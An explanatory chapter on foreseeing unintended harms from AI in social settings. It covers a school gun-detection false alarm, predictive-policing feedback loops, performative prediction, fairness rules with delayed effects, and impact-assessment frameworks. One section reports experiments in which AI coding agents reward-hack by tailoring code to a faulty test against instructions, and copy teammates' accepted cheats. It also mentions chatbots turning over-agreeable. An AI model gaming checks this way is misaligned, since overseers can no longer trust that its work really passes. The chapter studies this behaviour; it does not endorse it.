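# Anticipating unintended harms from AI systems in complex social settings

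## What unintended harm is and why it is hard to foresee

Unintended harm from an AI system is damage to people or institutions that the system's makers and users did not intend. A system can work as specified, with no malicious user, and still hurt someone because of the habits and pressures of the school or welfare office where it is used. Anticipating such harm means working out who might get hurt and how while there is still time to change the system, the way people use it, or the decision to use it at all.

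A case from Maryland shows how little has to go wrong for an AI system to contribute to harm. On the evening of 20 October 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School flagged a student, Taki Allen, who had been eating a bag of Doritos while he waited with friends for a ride home. The software, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, searches security-camera footage for objects that look like firearms. The timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) puts the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a police liaison had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23. According to a lawsuit that four teenagers filed in November 2026, described in *What is Omnilalert?*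 (Matthews, 2026), police drew their guns, made them kneel and handcuffed them.

Maryland's inspector general for education attributed the mistake largely to how the alert displayed on a phone. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported that the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the picture, and that a user who zooms in like that can miss the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the notification. The district sent such messages to principals only "for awareness purposes", so the harm came through a copy of the alert that nobody was supposed to act on. Omnilert told CNN, in a report that KVIA carried, that "the process functioned as intended", which is a defensible description of what the software and its reviewers did.

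### Harm, risk and impact

Harm is the damage itself. Allen went into therapy and, his grandfather told The Banner, avoids the benches where police stopped him. Risk is the prospect of harm, and analysts usually express it as a combination of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Andrews, in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, describes risk assessment as the applied science of anticipating how likely adverse consequences are, and risk management as the practice of reducing them as far as society supports. Impact is broader and covers any effect of a system, welcome or not. A Baltimore County councilman said that the district and the police had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes. If it did, those cases are part of the system's impact, as is the police stop.

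In this case, Omnilert is the developer, the organisation that builds the system, and the school district is the deployer, which puts it to use in a particular setting. One organisation may be both. The safety officials and the principal are direct stakeholders because they use the system. Allen and his friends are indirect stakeholders because it affects them although they never use it. The patrol officers were also indirect stakeholders in a way, since they were responding to a phone call and had not reviewed the alert themselves. Indirect stakeholders are easy to leave out of a design discussion because they are not customers, don't file bug reports, and often have no control over how the system affects them.

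"Unintended" and "unanticipated" mean different things, although social scientists have used them interchangeably for decades. A harm is unanticipated if nobody responsible for the system foresaw it, but they may well have foreseen a harm they did not intend. Andrews gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller that causes drowsiness. The doctor does not want the drowsiness but expects it, and tells the patient not to drive.

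The Kenwood case includes both anticipated and unanticipated harms. False alarms were unintended but anticipated, which is why human reviewers checked the software's alerts before police responded. Matthews reports the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software first flagged. The armed response to an alert that reviewers had already cancelled looks more like an unanticipated harm, and the inspector general found weaknesses in school procedures that allowed it. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the students' complaint that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". Taken literally, this is an overstatement, since a protocol existed and worked within two minutes. The complaint more fairly describes what happened afterwards, when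 people still had the original alert on their phones.

The distinction matters because "unintended" tends to work as an excuse. It suggests that nobody saw the harm coming, when sometimes somebody did and accepted it for the sake of a benefit. According to Andrews, futurists try to turn unanticipated consequences into anticipated ones. This helps, but it doesn't settle whether anyone will act on the warning or who is responsible for harms that they should have foreseen and did not.

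### Merton's five sources

The best-known list of causes of unintended consequences comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton's 1936 article "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". The first cause is ignorance, since people act on incomplete knowledge, either because learning more would take too long or because nobody knows more. For example, the maker of a chatbot companion for children cannot know how a ten-year-old who talks to it every day will manage friendships at thirty, because nobody who grew up using one has reached that age.

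Error is a different failing, in which people have a method that works in one situation and apply it to another out of habit. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, mention a clear example. Developers built general sentiment classifiers, which rate text as positive or negative, to assess product reviews, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent.

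Merton also pointed to immediate interest, which is wanting a result so much that one does not consider later effects. For example, an insurer might install a chatbot to shorten its telephone queue by the end of the quarter, and when the queue shrinks, nobody asks how many callers gave up. Basic values can have the same effect, though from a more respectable motive, when people believe an action is right in itself and so do not look hard at its consequences. A school board that feels a duty to do everything possible to prevent shootings might buy gun detection without asking how false alarms would affect its students.

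His last source is the self-defeating prediction, in which people respond to a public forecast in a way that makes it false. For example, a navigation app predicts that a side road will be clear, and so many drivers take it that it jams. The same mechanism makes foresight hard to evaluate. If a team predicts a harm and redesigns the product in time, the harm never occurs, and the prediction looks like needless worry to outsiders.

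These causes do not all have the same remedy. Research reduces ignorance, and an outside critic may catch an error, but neither helps much when the cause is a deadline or a conviction. Methods that supply knowledge and criticism should therefore help most where people want to know the answer. Andrews also observes that a failure to anticipate harm can look like a moral lapse when the cause is a lack of competence or poor incentives.

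### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a developer who wants to know what harm a system might do faces a problem of timing, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", because nobody can yet tell what the technology will do to society. Later the effects are visible, but by then people have arranged their work and money around the technology, which makes it harder to change.

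Baltimore County's experience suggests that software can become hard to withdraw once institutions build routines around it, even though a developer can alter the code overnight. The school district introduced Omnilert in 2023 and had it in every school by spring 2024. When the Kenwood incident exposed the trouble with cancelled alerts, the district was partway through a three-year, $2.6 million contract, and it responded with retraining and reminders. It may simply have judged the system worth keeping. But withdrawing it by then would have meant reworking the security routines of 165 schools, which would have been far easier in 2023.

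Collingridge advised deliberate trial and error, keeping technologies flexible and decisions reversible so that people learn from mistakes while the mistakes are still small. Institutions mostly wait instead. Andrews notes that a successful lawsuit typically requires evidence of harm, and that legislators usually take up an issue only after it has gathered headlines and organised advocates. Rules that follow evidence are less likely to waste resources on trivial concerns, but the evidence comes from people who have already been harmed.

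Today's methods for anticipating harm descend from technology assessment, which began in the United States in the 1960s, when analysts studied the likely social and economic consequences of projects such as supersonic transport. Some later versions included citizens as assessors, and a Dutch version used the findings to inform a technology's design while it was still being developed. Critics have complained from the start that a technology's proponents have too much influence over the results.

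### Why people misjudge remote effects

Collingridge's dilemma concerns what anyone can know at a given moment. Psychology also helps explain why people make poor use of what they do know. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to systemic risk, the chance of harm that spreads through institutions or society instead of stopping at single users.

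One obstacle is that people give less weight to outcomes further in the future, and the weight falls fastest close to the present. A common formula for this, hyperbolic discounting, gives the felt value of an outcome of size *A* after a delay *D* as *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1 per year, a harm of size 100 counts as 50 when it is a year away and about 9 when it is ten years away. This pattern also explains why people break resolutions. A team may sincerely agree in January to hold back a December launch for a safety review, then drop the review in November, when the drawbacks of delay are near and the harm is still remote.

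People also misread systems with delayed effects. In the beer game, a classroom simulation of a supply chain, players whose stock runs low order more, lose track of the orders already on their way, and end up with a glut. Fröhling and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people persistently misjudge feedback and accumulation in simulated systems. People have many chances to make the same mistake with an AI system in a large organisation, because complaints and resignations may arrive months after the change that caused them and the system's outputs can feed back into its inputs.

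People also misjudge rare events. They often neglect unlikely catastrophes, and their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. But they tend to overweight a small probability when someone describes it vividly, and to underweight it when they have only their own uneventful experience to go on. American schools plan for shootings, which are rare but vivid. Planners are much less likely to think about a police stop that follows a cancelled alert, because it is both rare and dull.

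Thinking abstractly can also make harms hard to foresee. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, space, social relevance or certainty. Fröhling and colleagues argue that systemic risks are distant in all of these ways, so people picture them too vaguely to see the interactions that would make them spread. For example, "This tool could erode trust in the school" mentions no specific person or object, such as a principal or a phone, so a designer can't tell from it what to fix.

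Most of this evidence comes from studies of individuals making choices unrelated to AI, and Fröhling and colleagues extend it to AI by argument. That extension is plausible, but it is much less certain how strongly each bias affects people on a product team, who work with colleagues, procedures and lawyers.

### Failures of imagination

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began to require a statement of broader impact in each paper. In an early attempt to see how AI researchers tried to foresee harms, Boyarskaya and colleagues read the statements in 35 papers that had appeared online before the conference. They took their central idea from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who thought that forecasts go wrong in two ways. One is a failure of nerve, the inability to believe that something new is possible, which they considered unlikely because AI was so popular.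 The other is a failure of imagination, a picture of the future too limited to capture what it will be like.

They found that many of the statements were thin. Some researchers wrote as if harm meant only war or mass disaster, or as if it meant whatever got in the way of deployment. Others left the responsibility to downstream engineers and users, and theorists suggested that theory had no impact to discuss. In one statement, researchers acknowledged that a failure of their method might confuse researchers or engineers, but ruled out any negative ethical or societal consequences. In the better statements, researchers admitted uncertainty and were specific, for example by identifying the crowdworkers who label data as people a new technique might hurt.

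The sample was small, Boyarskaya and colleagues gave no counts for their themes, and the researchers were meeting a new requirement for the first time. Boyarskaya's group also offered its diagnosis of poor imagination as a conjecture. Merton's immediate interest would explain several of the statements just as well, since some read like a sales pitch, and a researcher who wants a paper accepted has little reason to dwell on the damage it might do. The difference matters because better prompts and working with a wider range of people can help researchers imagine harms, but countering a bad incentive takes someone with the power to reject the work.

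Boyarskaya and colleagues doubted that general checklists would be enough, because a list written for every technology fits none of them closely and can narrow what people think to consider. They asked for attention to the particular setting, everyone a system affects and how much control those people have over it. Project teams can use several existing methods to do this, in roughly the following order. They can start with a context analysis, which describes the system's purpose, the people it affects and its surroundings. They can then use harm taxonomies, hazard analysis and incident databases to consider what has gone wrong elsewhere. Next, they can consult the people who will use the system or be affected by it, and review scenarios by tracing concrete chains of events. Simulations, pilots and staged rollouts then replace some of the conjecture with observation, and the team can report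 its findings to decision-makers in an impact assessment.

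## How social settings produce harms that product tests miss

A product test usually runs a system on previously collected cases and compares its outputs with known answers. This works well for software that reads postcodes, because a misread postcode doesn't change how people write the next one. It works much less well when the outputs lead to decisions about people, because using the system can change who appears in the data, how they behave and what they can afford, while the test set stays the same. Other harms start in the institution that uses the software. The Kenwood alert, for example, went wrong after it reached a principal's phone, which no test on a library of firearm images would have revealed.

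### Decisions that produce the next data

Predictive policing software uses past incident records to recommend where officers should patrol. Officers log the incidents they find there, and the software uses those new records to make its next recommendation. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, call incidents that officers find "discovered" incidents, to distinguish them from the "reported" incidents that residents phone in.

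They modelled the loop as an urn, a standard device in probability theory. The urn holds a red ball for each incident on record in district A and a black ball for each one in district B. Every day the department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. Suppose the two districts have exactly the same crime rate and each starts with one incident on record. Counting only the days on which the officer finds something, one possible run goes like this:

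| Round | Records in A and B | Chance that the officer goes to A | Where the officer finds a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 50% | A |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 67% | A |
| 3 | 3 and 1 | 75% | B |
| 4 | 3 and 2 | 60% | A |
| 5 | 4 and 2 | 67% | A |
| 6 | 5 and 2 | 71% | |

After five finds, A has a 71 percent chance of getting the officer each day, although B has just as much crime. More rounds do not correct this. Each new ball shifts the proportions less than the one before, so the split settles at a level set by chance. A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. From a start of one ball each, every split is equally likely, so there is a 50 percent chance that one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols. A longer history makes the result less random but preserves whatever imbalance it contains. If the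 records start at 60 and 40, perhaps because the department used to patrol A more heavily, A's long-run share will probably be within five points of 60 percent.

In the urn model, small real differences between areas grow. If an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11 percent chance in area B, a proportionate split of patrols would be about 48 to 52. But each visit to B adds slightly more balls on average than a visit to A, so B gets more visits, and in the long run it gets every patrol.

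A team that tested the software on last month's log would probably be satisfied, because most of the recorded incidents happened where the software predicted. But they matched because the officer was in those places, and the log omits crimes that no officer saw.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with data from Oakland, California, comparing the two districts with the most recorded incidents. Estimates of drug use implied that the top district should get 56.7 percent of the patrols, but the model sent it all of them. Adding incidents reported to police, at the same weight as those police discovered themselves, reduced the error but did not remove it. To correct it, they propose discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often police visit. If officers spend 90 percent of their days in district A and the rest in B, the department drops 90 percent of the incidents they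 discover in A and 10 percent of those they discover in B before updating the model. When Ensign's group tried this in simulations of PredPol, a commercial system, its predictions fluctuated around the right split. However, the method assumes that discovered and reported incidents both track the true crime rate, and the group acknowledges considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and by type of crime.

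More recent work suggests that the urn model is too simple. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems on real crime data from Baltimore. Bias grew over time in most scenarios, but not steadily. It could subside when crime shifted towards other neighbourhoods, then intensify again. The loop is therefore less inevitable than in the urn model, but also harder to detect, because an audit during a lull might find little wrong.

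Policing is the best-studied case, but there are others. An employer learns how well applicants perform only if it hires them, and a chatbot can become over-agreeable if its developer trains it on users' approval.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Patrol software mainly changes which crimes police record, but other predictions change the outcome itself. A bank that rates an applicant as a high risk may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions that influence what they predict "performative". Merton's self-defeating forecasts are also performative, but they make the predicted outcome less likely.

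Ordinary machine learning looks for the model with the lowest average error on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's parameters, *D*(θ) is the distribution of people and outcomes that results from putting that model to use. The developer should then care about the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[loss(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

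Here *z* is one case, such as an applicant and whether they repaid, and E is the average over all cases. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the conditions that determine whether they come true, but a test on a fixed dataset holds those conditions constant.

When a model's accuracy slips, developers usually retrain it on newer data. A model is at a stable point if retraining it on the data its own use produces gives back the same model. It is then the best predictor of the world it has helped to create, but that is not necessarily reassuring.

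Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same formulas can describe a lender. Suppose half of all applicants are risky and half are safe. The lender's model has one parameter, θ, and predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for risky applicants and 0.5 − θ for safe ones. The lender bases interest rates on these predictions, and the interest rates affect defaults, so the actual default rates are 0.7 + 0.25θ and 0.3 − 0.25θ. If the lender starts by treating everyone alike, with θ = 0, it observes default rates of 70 and 30 percent and retrains the model to θ = 0.2. The new interest rates raise defaults among risky applicants to 75 percent, so the next model has θ = 0.25, and the one after that 0.2625. With further retraining, θ converges to 0.2/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.267, where the model correctly predicts that 76.7 percent of risky applicants will default.

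An auditor would find this model perfectly calibrated, because its predicted default rates match the observed ones. Yet using it has widened the gap in default rates between the two types of applicant from 40 percentage points to 53. Minimising the performative risk directly is even worse for risky applicants, because the loss, here squared error, measures only prediction accuracy and not harm to borrowers. The minimum is at θ = 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4, where the model predicts a default rate of 90 percent for these applicants and the actual rate is 80 percent. The predictions are no longer calibrated, but the average squared error falls from 0.179 to 0.170 because outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict.

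In their review *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) separate two ways a model can come to predict well: learning, in which it picks up patterns that already exist, and steering, in which its use moves people towards outcomes that make its predictions correct. An accuracy score does not distinguish between them. The problem can be more serious in medicine. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) argue that a model can be accurate and still cause harm. If doctors withheld a treatment from patients who were predicted to die, and the patients died for lack of it, each death would count as a correct prediction. Some predictions are also made in order to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting a medical condition in time to prevent it.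 If prevention works, the prediction looks wrong in the next year's data.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and if small changes to the model have only small effects on the population. Without those conditions, the predictions can oscillate forever. In one of their examples, any prediction below one half makes an event certain and any other prediction prevents it, so retraining alternates between predictions of 1 and 0.

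*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to a wide class of methods that update as data arrive. It shows that these methods converge to performative stability if their regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Regret is the accumulated gap between a method's losses and those of the best fixed model in hindsight. This result is useful to a developer who wants predictions to stop drifting, but it does not help the risky borrowers above, because their lender was already at a stable point.

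### Harm that arrives after the decision

Developers often add fairness rules to a system to prevent harm, and they usually check those rules by looking at the system's decisions. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied what happens to borrowers after the decision. In their simulation, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a person's credit score and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises someone's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. At 70 percent the expected change is a gain of 7.5 points (0.7 × 75 − 0.3 × 150), and at 60 percent it is a loss of 15 points.

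The bank's break-even point is higher than the applicant's. If a default costs the bank four times as much as a repaid loan earns, it makes money only on people whose chance of repayment is above 80 percent. A bank that maximises profit will therefore turn away applicants whose chance is between 67 and 80 percent, even though a loan would help them on average. A rule that gets the bank to lend more to a disadvantaged group can help applicants in this range. But each extra loan to someone below 67 percent lowers the group's expected score, and if the bank makes enough of these loans, the group ends up worse off than if it had received none.

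Liu and colleagues compared a bank free to maximise profit with banks under two fairness rules, using the score distributions for Black and white consumers in a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Demographic parity requires a bank to lend to the same proportion of each group, and equal opportunity requires it to lend to the same proportion of those in each group who would repay. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation did not.

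Group size helps explain the result. White consumers made up 82 percent of the simulated population, so a bank that had to equalise its lending rates would lose more by refusing profitable white applicants than by lending too freely to the small Black minority. When defaults cost ten times what repaid loans earned, the bank needed a repayment chance of about 91 percent to break even, so it lent more cautiously. Under those conditions, neither rule lowered Black borrowers' average score.

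A tester could use a file of past applicants to confirm that the bank lends to both groups at the same rate. But the file records each person's score at a single moment, so the test would miss the later fall in scores. Liu's group modelled one round of lending, assumed values for the gains and penalties, and assumed that a refusal doesn't lower an applicant's score. The result is good evidence that a well-meant rule can backfire, but it doesn't show how often real lenders' rules have done so.

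Delayed effects can also favour fairness. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that the usual trade-off between a lender's performance and fairness can disappear after deployment. Applicants just below the lender's break-even point cost it little when it accepts them, and those who repay return as better customers. On the same kind of credit data, when the lender counted only the results of loans it made, policies that gave fairness a very small weight did worse than some fairer policy, which was at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group and better for one of them.

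Some lenders may judge a policy by how accurately it sorts good risks from bad. A borrower who defaults and drops to a very low score becomes easy to reject correctly, so the lender's measured performance can improve because its customers are worse off. This resembles the problem with the performative risk. Valdrighi and colleagues conclude that a gain for the decision-maker is not evidence that the people it accepted are better off.

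### New settings and neglected institutions

In all these models, a population reacts to a decision rule that the institution applies exactly as written, but real institutions seldom apply rules that way. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) trace many failures to a habit taught early in computer science, that of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. They describe five "traps" that follow from this habit. Their running example is software that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, to help judges decide whom to release before trial.

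The framing trap is testing only the software for a property, such as fairness, that depends on the whole procedure. For example, a tool might recommend detention for 20 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants. Judges might follow every recommendation to detain, but overrule the recommendation to release for 15 percent of the Black defendants who receive one and 5 percent of the white defendants who do. The courts would then detain 32 percent of Black defendants and 24 percent of white defendants. The developer's guarantee of equal rates would hold for the recommendations but not for detention, which also depends on the judges.

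A tool can also change how judges make decisions, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. Some judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, while others may resent a private company's influence on their work, and either reaction can shift as the scores become routine. The tool may also change what sentencing is meant to achieve. Criminal law recognises at least seven reasons for punishment, including rehabilitation and deterrence. A risk score is relevant to one of them, keeping dangerous people off the streets, and judges may give that reason more weight simply because it comes with a number. Records from before the tool was introduced can't show these effects, because judges had no scores to react to.

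Developers can fall into the portability trap when they move a tool to a new setting. Programmers value code that works anywhere, and the same method can sort loan applicants, job candidates and defendants. The sentiment classifiers that ended up predicting suicidal intent are an extreme case, but even two courts in the same country may differ enough to cause trouble. Selbst and colleagues borrow an older example from the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or how people there metered and paid for electricity, and a laboratory test in France could hardly have revealed these problems. This is also a reason to try a tool on live local cases, as Amsterdam did with its welfare model.

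Mathematical definitions of fairness can also leave out part of what fairness means, a problem called the formalism trap. Journalists at ProPublica criticised COMPAS, a risk score for defendants, because its error rates differed between groups. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the score was equally accurate for each group. Calculation can't settle which standard should count, and some ideas of fairness concern the reason for a decision rather than its outcome. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal, though a dataset would record the same dismissal.

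The solutionism trap is the failure to ask whether the problem needs technology. A team that begins with a model and gradually adds context around it never compares using the model with not using one.

Selbst and colleagues support their account of these traps with argument and cases from sociology, but they don't estimate how common each trap is. They suggest that developers analyse at least one social element, such as a judge's discretion, together with the software. But a tool that closely fits one court's habits will need more work before another court can use it, so a company selling to both has a reason to leave judges out of its analysis.

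### Spread among AI agents

AI systems increasingly operate among other AI systems. Companies now run teams of agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and these agents read one another's work as they go. But developers still mostly test agents one at a time.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined what product tests can miss. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in how the work is checked. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments in which 20,111 agents each had to solve a programming problem. One of the problem's tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

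Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's previous submission and labelled it accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33 percent cheated. A follow-up experiment traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that weren't given it.

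Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the file, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented this. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

This may be because an accepted cheat gives an agent both a sign that cheating is permitted and a working method. The labels clearly matter, since the same code spread much further when the file marked it as accepted. But every honest solution failed, so an agent could learn from even a rejected cheat how to get past the faulty test.

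Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent in the round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

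Whether agents copy cheats also depends on the model. Most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying cheats than an OpenAI one, so the ranking may not carry over to other settings. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

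There are signs of similar behaviour outside this design. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes one agent's trick spreading through a shared library of accepted work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* draws a more tentative conclusion from the incidents it reviews, because the agents that picked up bad behaviour from others may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

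Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by warning others early. In the networks, warnings that the test was faulty held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without them. In the smaller teams, 20 percent of agents cheated after a warning in the team chat if the file had left the earlier cheat unlabelled, but 82 percent did if the file had already marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

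## Context analysis: describing the use, the people and the surroundings

In context analysis, a team describes what a system is for, who uses it, whom it affects and what surrounds it, and looks for possible harms as it does so. This lets the team consider, before the system goes live, people whom a test on past cases leaves out, such as a judge who overrules a score or a borrower who can't afford a new interest rate. The work can start before anyone has built anything, when Collingridge thought change was easiest.

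### Six steps, applied to a companion chatbot

In an invented example, a town council runs a befriending service in which volunteers phone isolated adults once a week. The service has 400 clients and a long waiting list, so the council plans to license a companion chatbot for lonely adults that remembers what they tell it and sometimes starts conversations. A start-up builds the app on a language model it rents from a larger company. The council and the start-up could reasonably list the harms below, but nobody has measured how often they occur.

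The team begins with the purpose and the intended users. The start-up might describe the purpose as "daily conversation for adults who live alone". By that standard, the app succeeds with a man who talks to it for four hours a day and no longer rings his sister. If the council writes instead that clients should feel less lonely and see other people at least as often as before, his case becomes a harm to watch for. In *Map*, a page of suggested actions, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also advises teams to flag "latent incentives". For example, if the council pays per active client, the start-up earns more from people who cannot do without the app.

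Next, the team describes the deployment environment and the system's known limitations. Clients use the app alone at home, often at night, and some have early dementia. The council's office closes at five. If the app responds to talk of suicide by giving the council's number, a client who mentions suicide at three in the morning reaches an answering machine. Someone testing only the app's replies would miss this problem, because the number is correct. One known limitation is that the larger company can replace the rented model. This may change the app's manner overnight, and a client who thought of the app as a friend may feel that the friend has gone.

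The third step is to list the stakeholders. The direct ones are the clients and the council staff who read the app's alerts. The indirect ones include relatives, volunteers and anyone the clients talk about. A client who worries aloud about her daughter's debts puts the daughter's finances into a company's records without her consent. Relatives may also phone less often because they assume the client has company.

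*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali), a framework for anticipating harms from biased systems, sorts stakeholders by influence. Active stakeholders build, run or use a system, while passive ones may be affected by it without contributing to how it works. This distinction suits hiring software, where the recruiter uses the system and the applicant is affected by the result. It is less useful for a companion app, where a lonely user counts as active even though she has little say in how the app works and may be the person it hurts most.

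The team then lists other foreseeable uses. Clients will ask whether they can take two medicines together, and some teenagers will lie about their age to get an account. The council might also misuse the app. For example, a manager with a tight budget might search the conversations for signs that a client could cope without home help. NIST calls such uses "off-label", a term borrowed from medicine. An analysis that covered only lonely adults chatting with the app would leave them out.

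The fifth step is to record what the system replaces and how well that worked. Volunteers chat with clients, but they also notice slurred speech or a phone that nobody answers. If they raise an alarm on one call in 500, weekly calls to 400 clients would produce about 42 alarms a year. A council that replaced the calls with the app would lose those alarms unless someone designed a substitute. People on the waiting list get no calls now, so the app could help them while harming existing clients. NIST also suggests considering alternatives without AI, which here might mean paying someone to recruit more volunteers.

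Last, the team decides which people, which parts of the system and how long a period the analysis will cover. Most teams will have assumed these limits from the start, and this is the time to write them down and question them. An analysis that covers only the conversations can identify only bad conversations as harms, so it would miss harms that affect the whole befriending service over several years. For example, volunteers may gradually leave once the app is in use, leaving the council with no alternative if the start-up closes.

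### What NIST and ISO ask for

Two current frameworks cover most of these steps. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build, buy or use AI. Version 1.0 is still current, but NIST is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST now asks for demographic diversity among the people who describe a system's context. That wording may well be removed, but the other steps seem more likely to stay.

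The framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and context analysis is part of map. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) splits this function into five categories with 18 subcategories. A team establishes the context, classifies the system by task and method, and compares its expected benefits and costs with suitable benchmarks. It then maps the risks of every component, including other companies' software and data, and estimates how likely and how large each effect on people would be. For the companion chatbot, mapping the components should reveal the rented model, which the council might otherwise never hear about.

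After this analysis, the organisation should know enough to make a first decision about whether to go ahead. NIST's voluntary guide suggests that an organisation may consider stopping if the risks are too difficult to map. This advice is useful because a team with a deadline can easily treat a setting it doesn't understand as one where it has found no harm.

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005) is a 39-page standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), first published in May 2025. It offers guidance to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and ISO recommends repeating the assessment from design through to monitoring after release. An impact assessment needs the same description of the system and its surroundings as a context analysis,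 but it also covers what the organisation will do about the effects it finds.

The six steps correspond to NIST's categories and ISO's section headings roughly as follows:

| Step | NIST's Map function | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and intended users | Intended purposes, types of user and their expectations; business value | System purpose; intended uses |
| Environment and known limitations | Prospective settings; the system's knowledge limits; human oversight | Geographical area and languages; complexity and constraints of the environment |
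| Stakeholders | Effects on individuals, groups, communities, organisations and society | Directly affected parties; other relevant parties |
| Other foreseeable uses | "Off-label" uses, in the suggested actions | Unintended uses; reasonably foreseeable misuse |
| What the system replaces | Benefits and costs against benchmarks; alternatives without AI, in the suggested actions | No separate heading |
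| Boundary | Targeted scope of application | Scope of the assessment |

Because of the gap in the last column, a team assessing the companion chatbot could work through all of ISO's headings without asking what the volunteers used to do.

ISO's definitions also affect what a team will find. The final draft of ISO's standard, from January 2025, defines an interested party as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, be affected by it, or "perceive itself to be affected". The last part is useful here because a volunteer who wrongly believes that the council is about to replace her may leave, and her clients would then lose their calls.

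The definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse is narrower, covering uses that the developer did not intend but that can result from the "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". A note to the definition mentions children among the users whose behaviour a team should consider, but a strict reader could still leave out a fifteen-year-old, because he is not an intended user of an app for adults. It is safer to list him under unintended use, which the draft defines as use for which the system is not designed.

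### Four questions from value sensitive design

Value sensitive design treats human values, such as privacy and autonomy, as design requirements for technology. Fröhling and colleagues credit a 2007 paper by Nathan and colleagues with four criteria for examining a new technology. A team can use these as questions: whom does the technology affect besides its users, which values does it support or undermine, what happens in the long term, and what happens once it is in widespread use?

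A team that has already listed its stakeholders can still find more by asking whom each feature affects besides its users. For example, if the app can send messages on a client's behalf, everyone who receives one becomes an indirect stakeholder.

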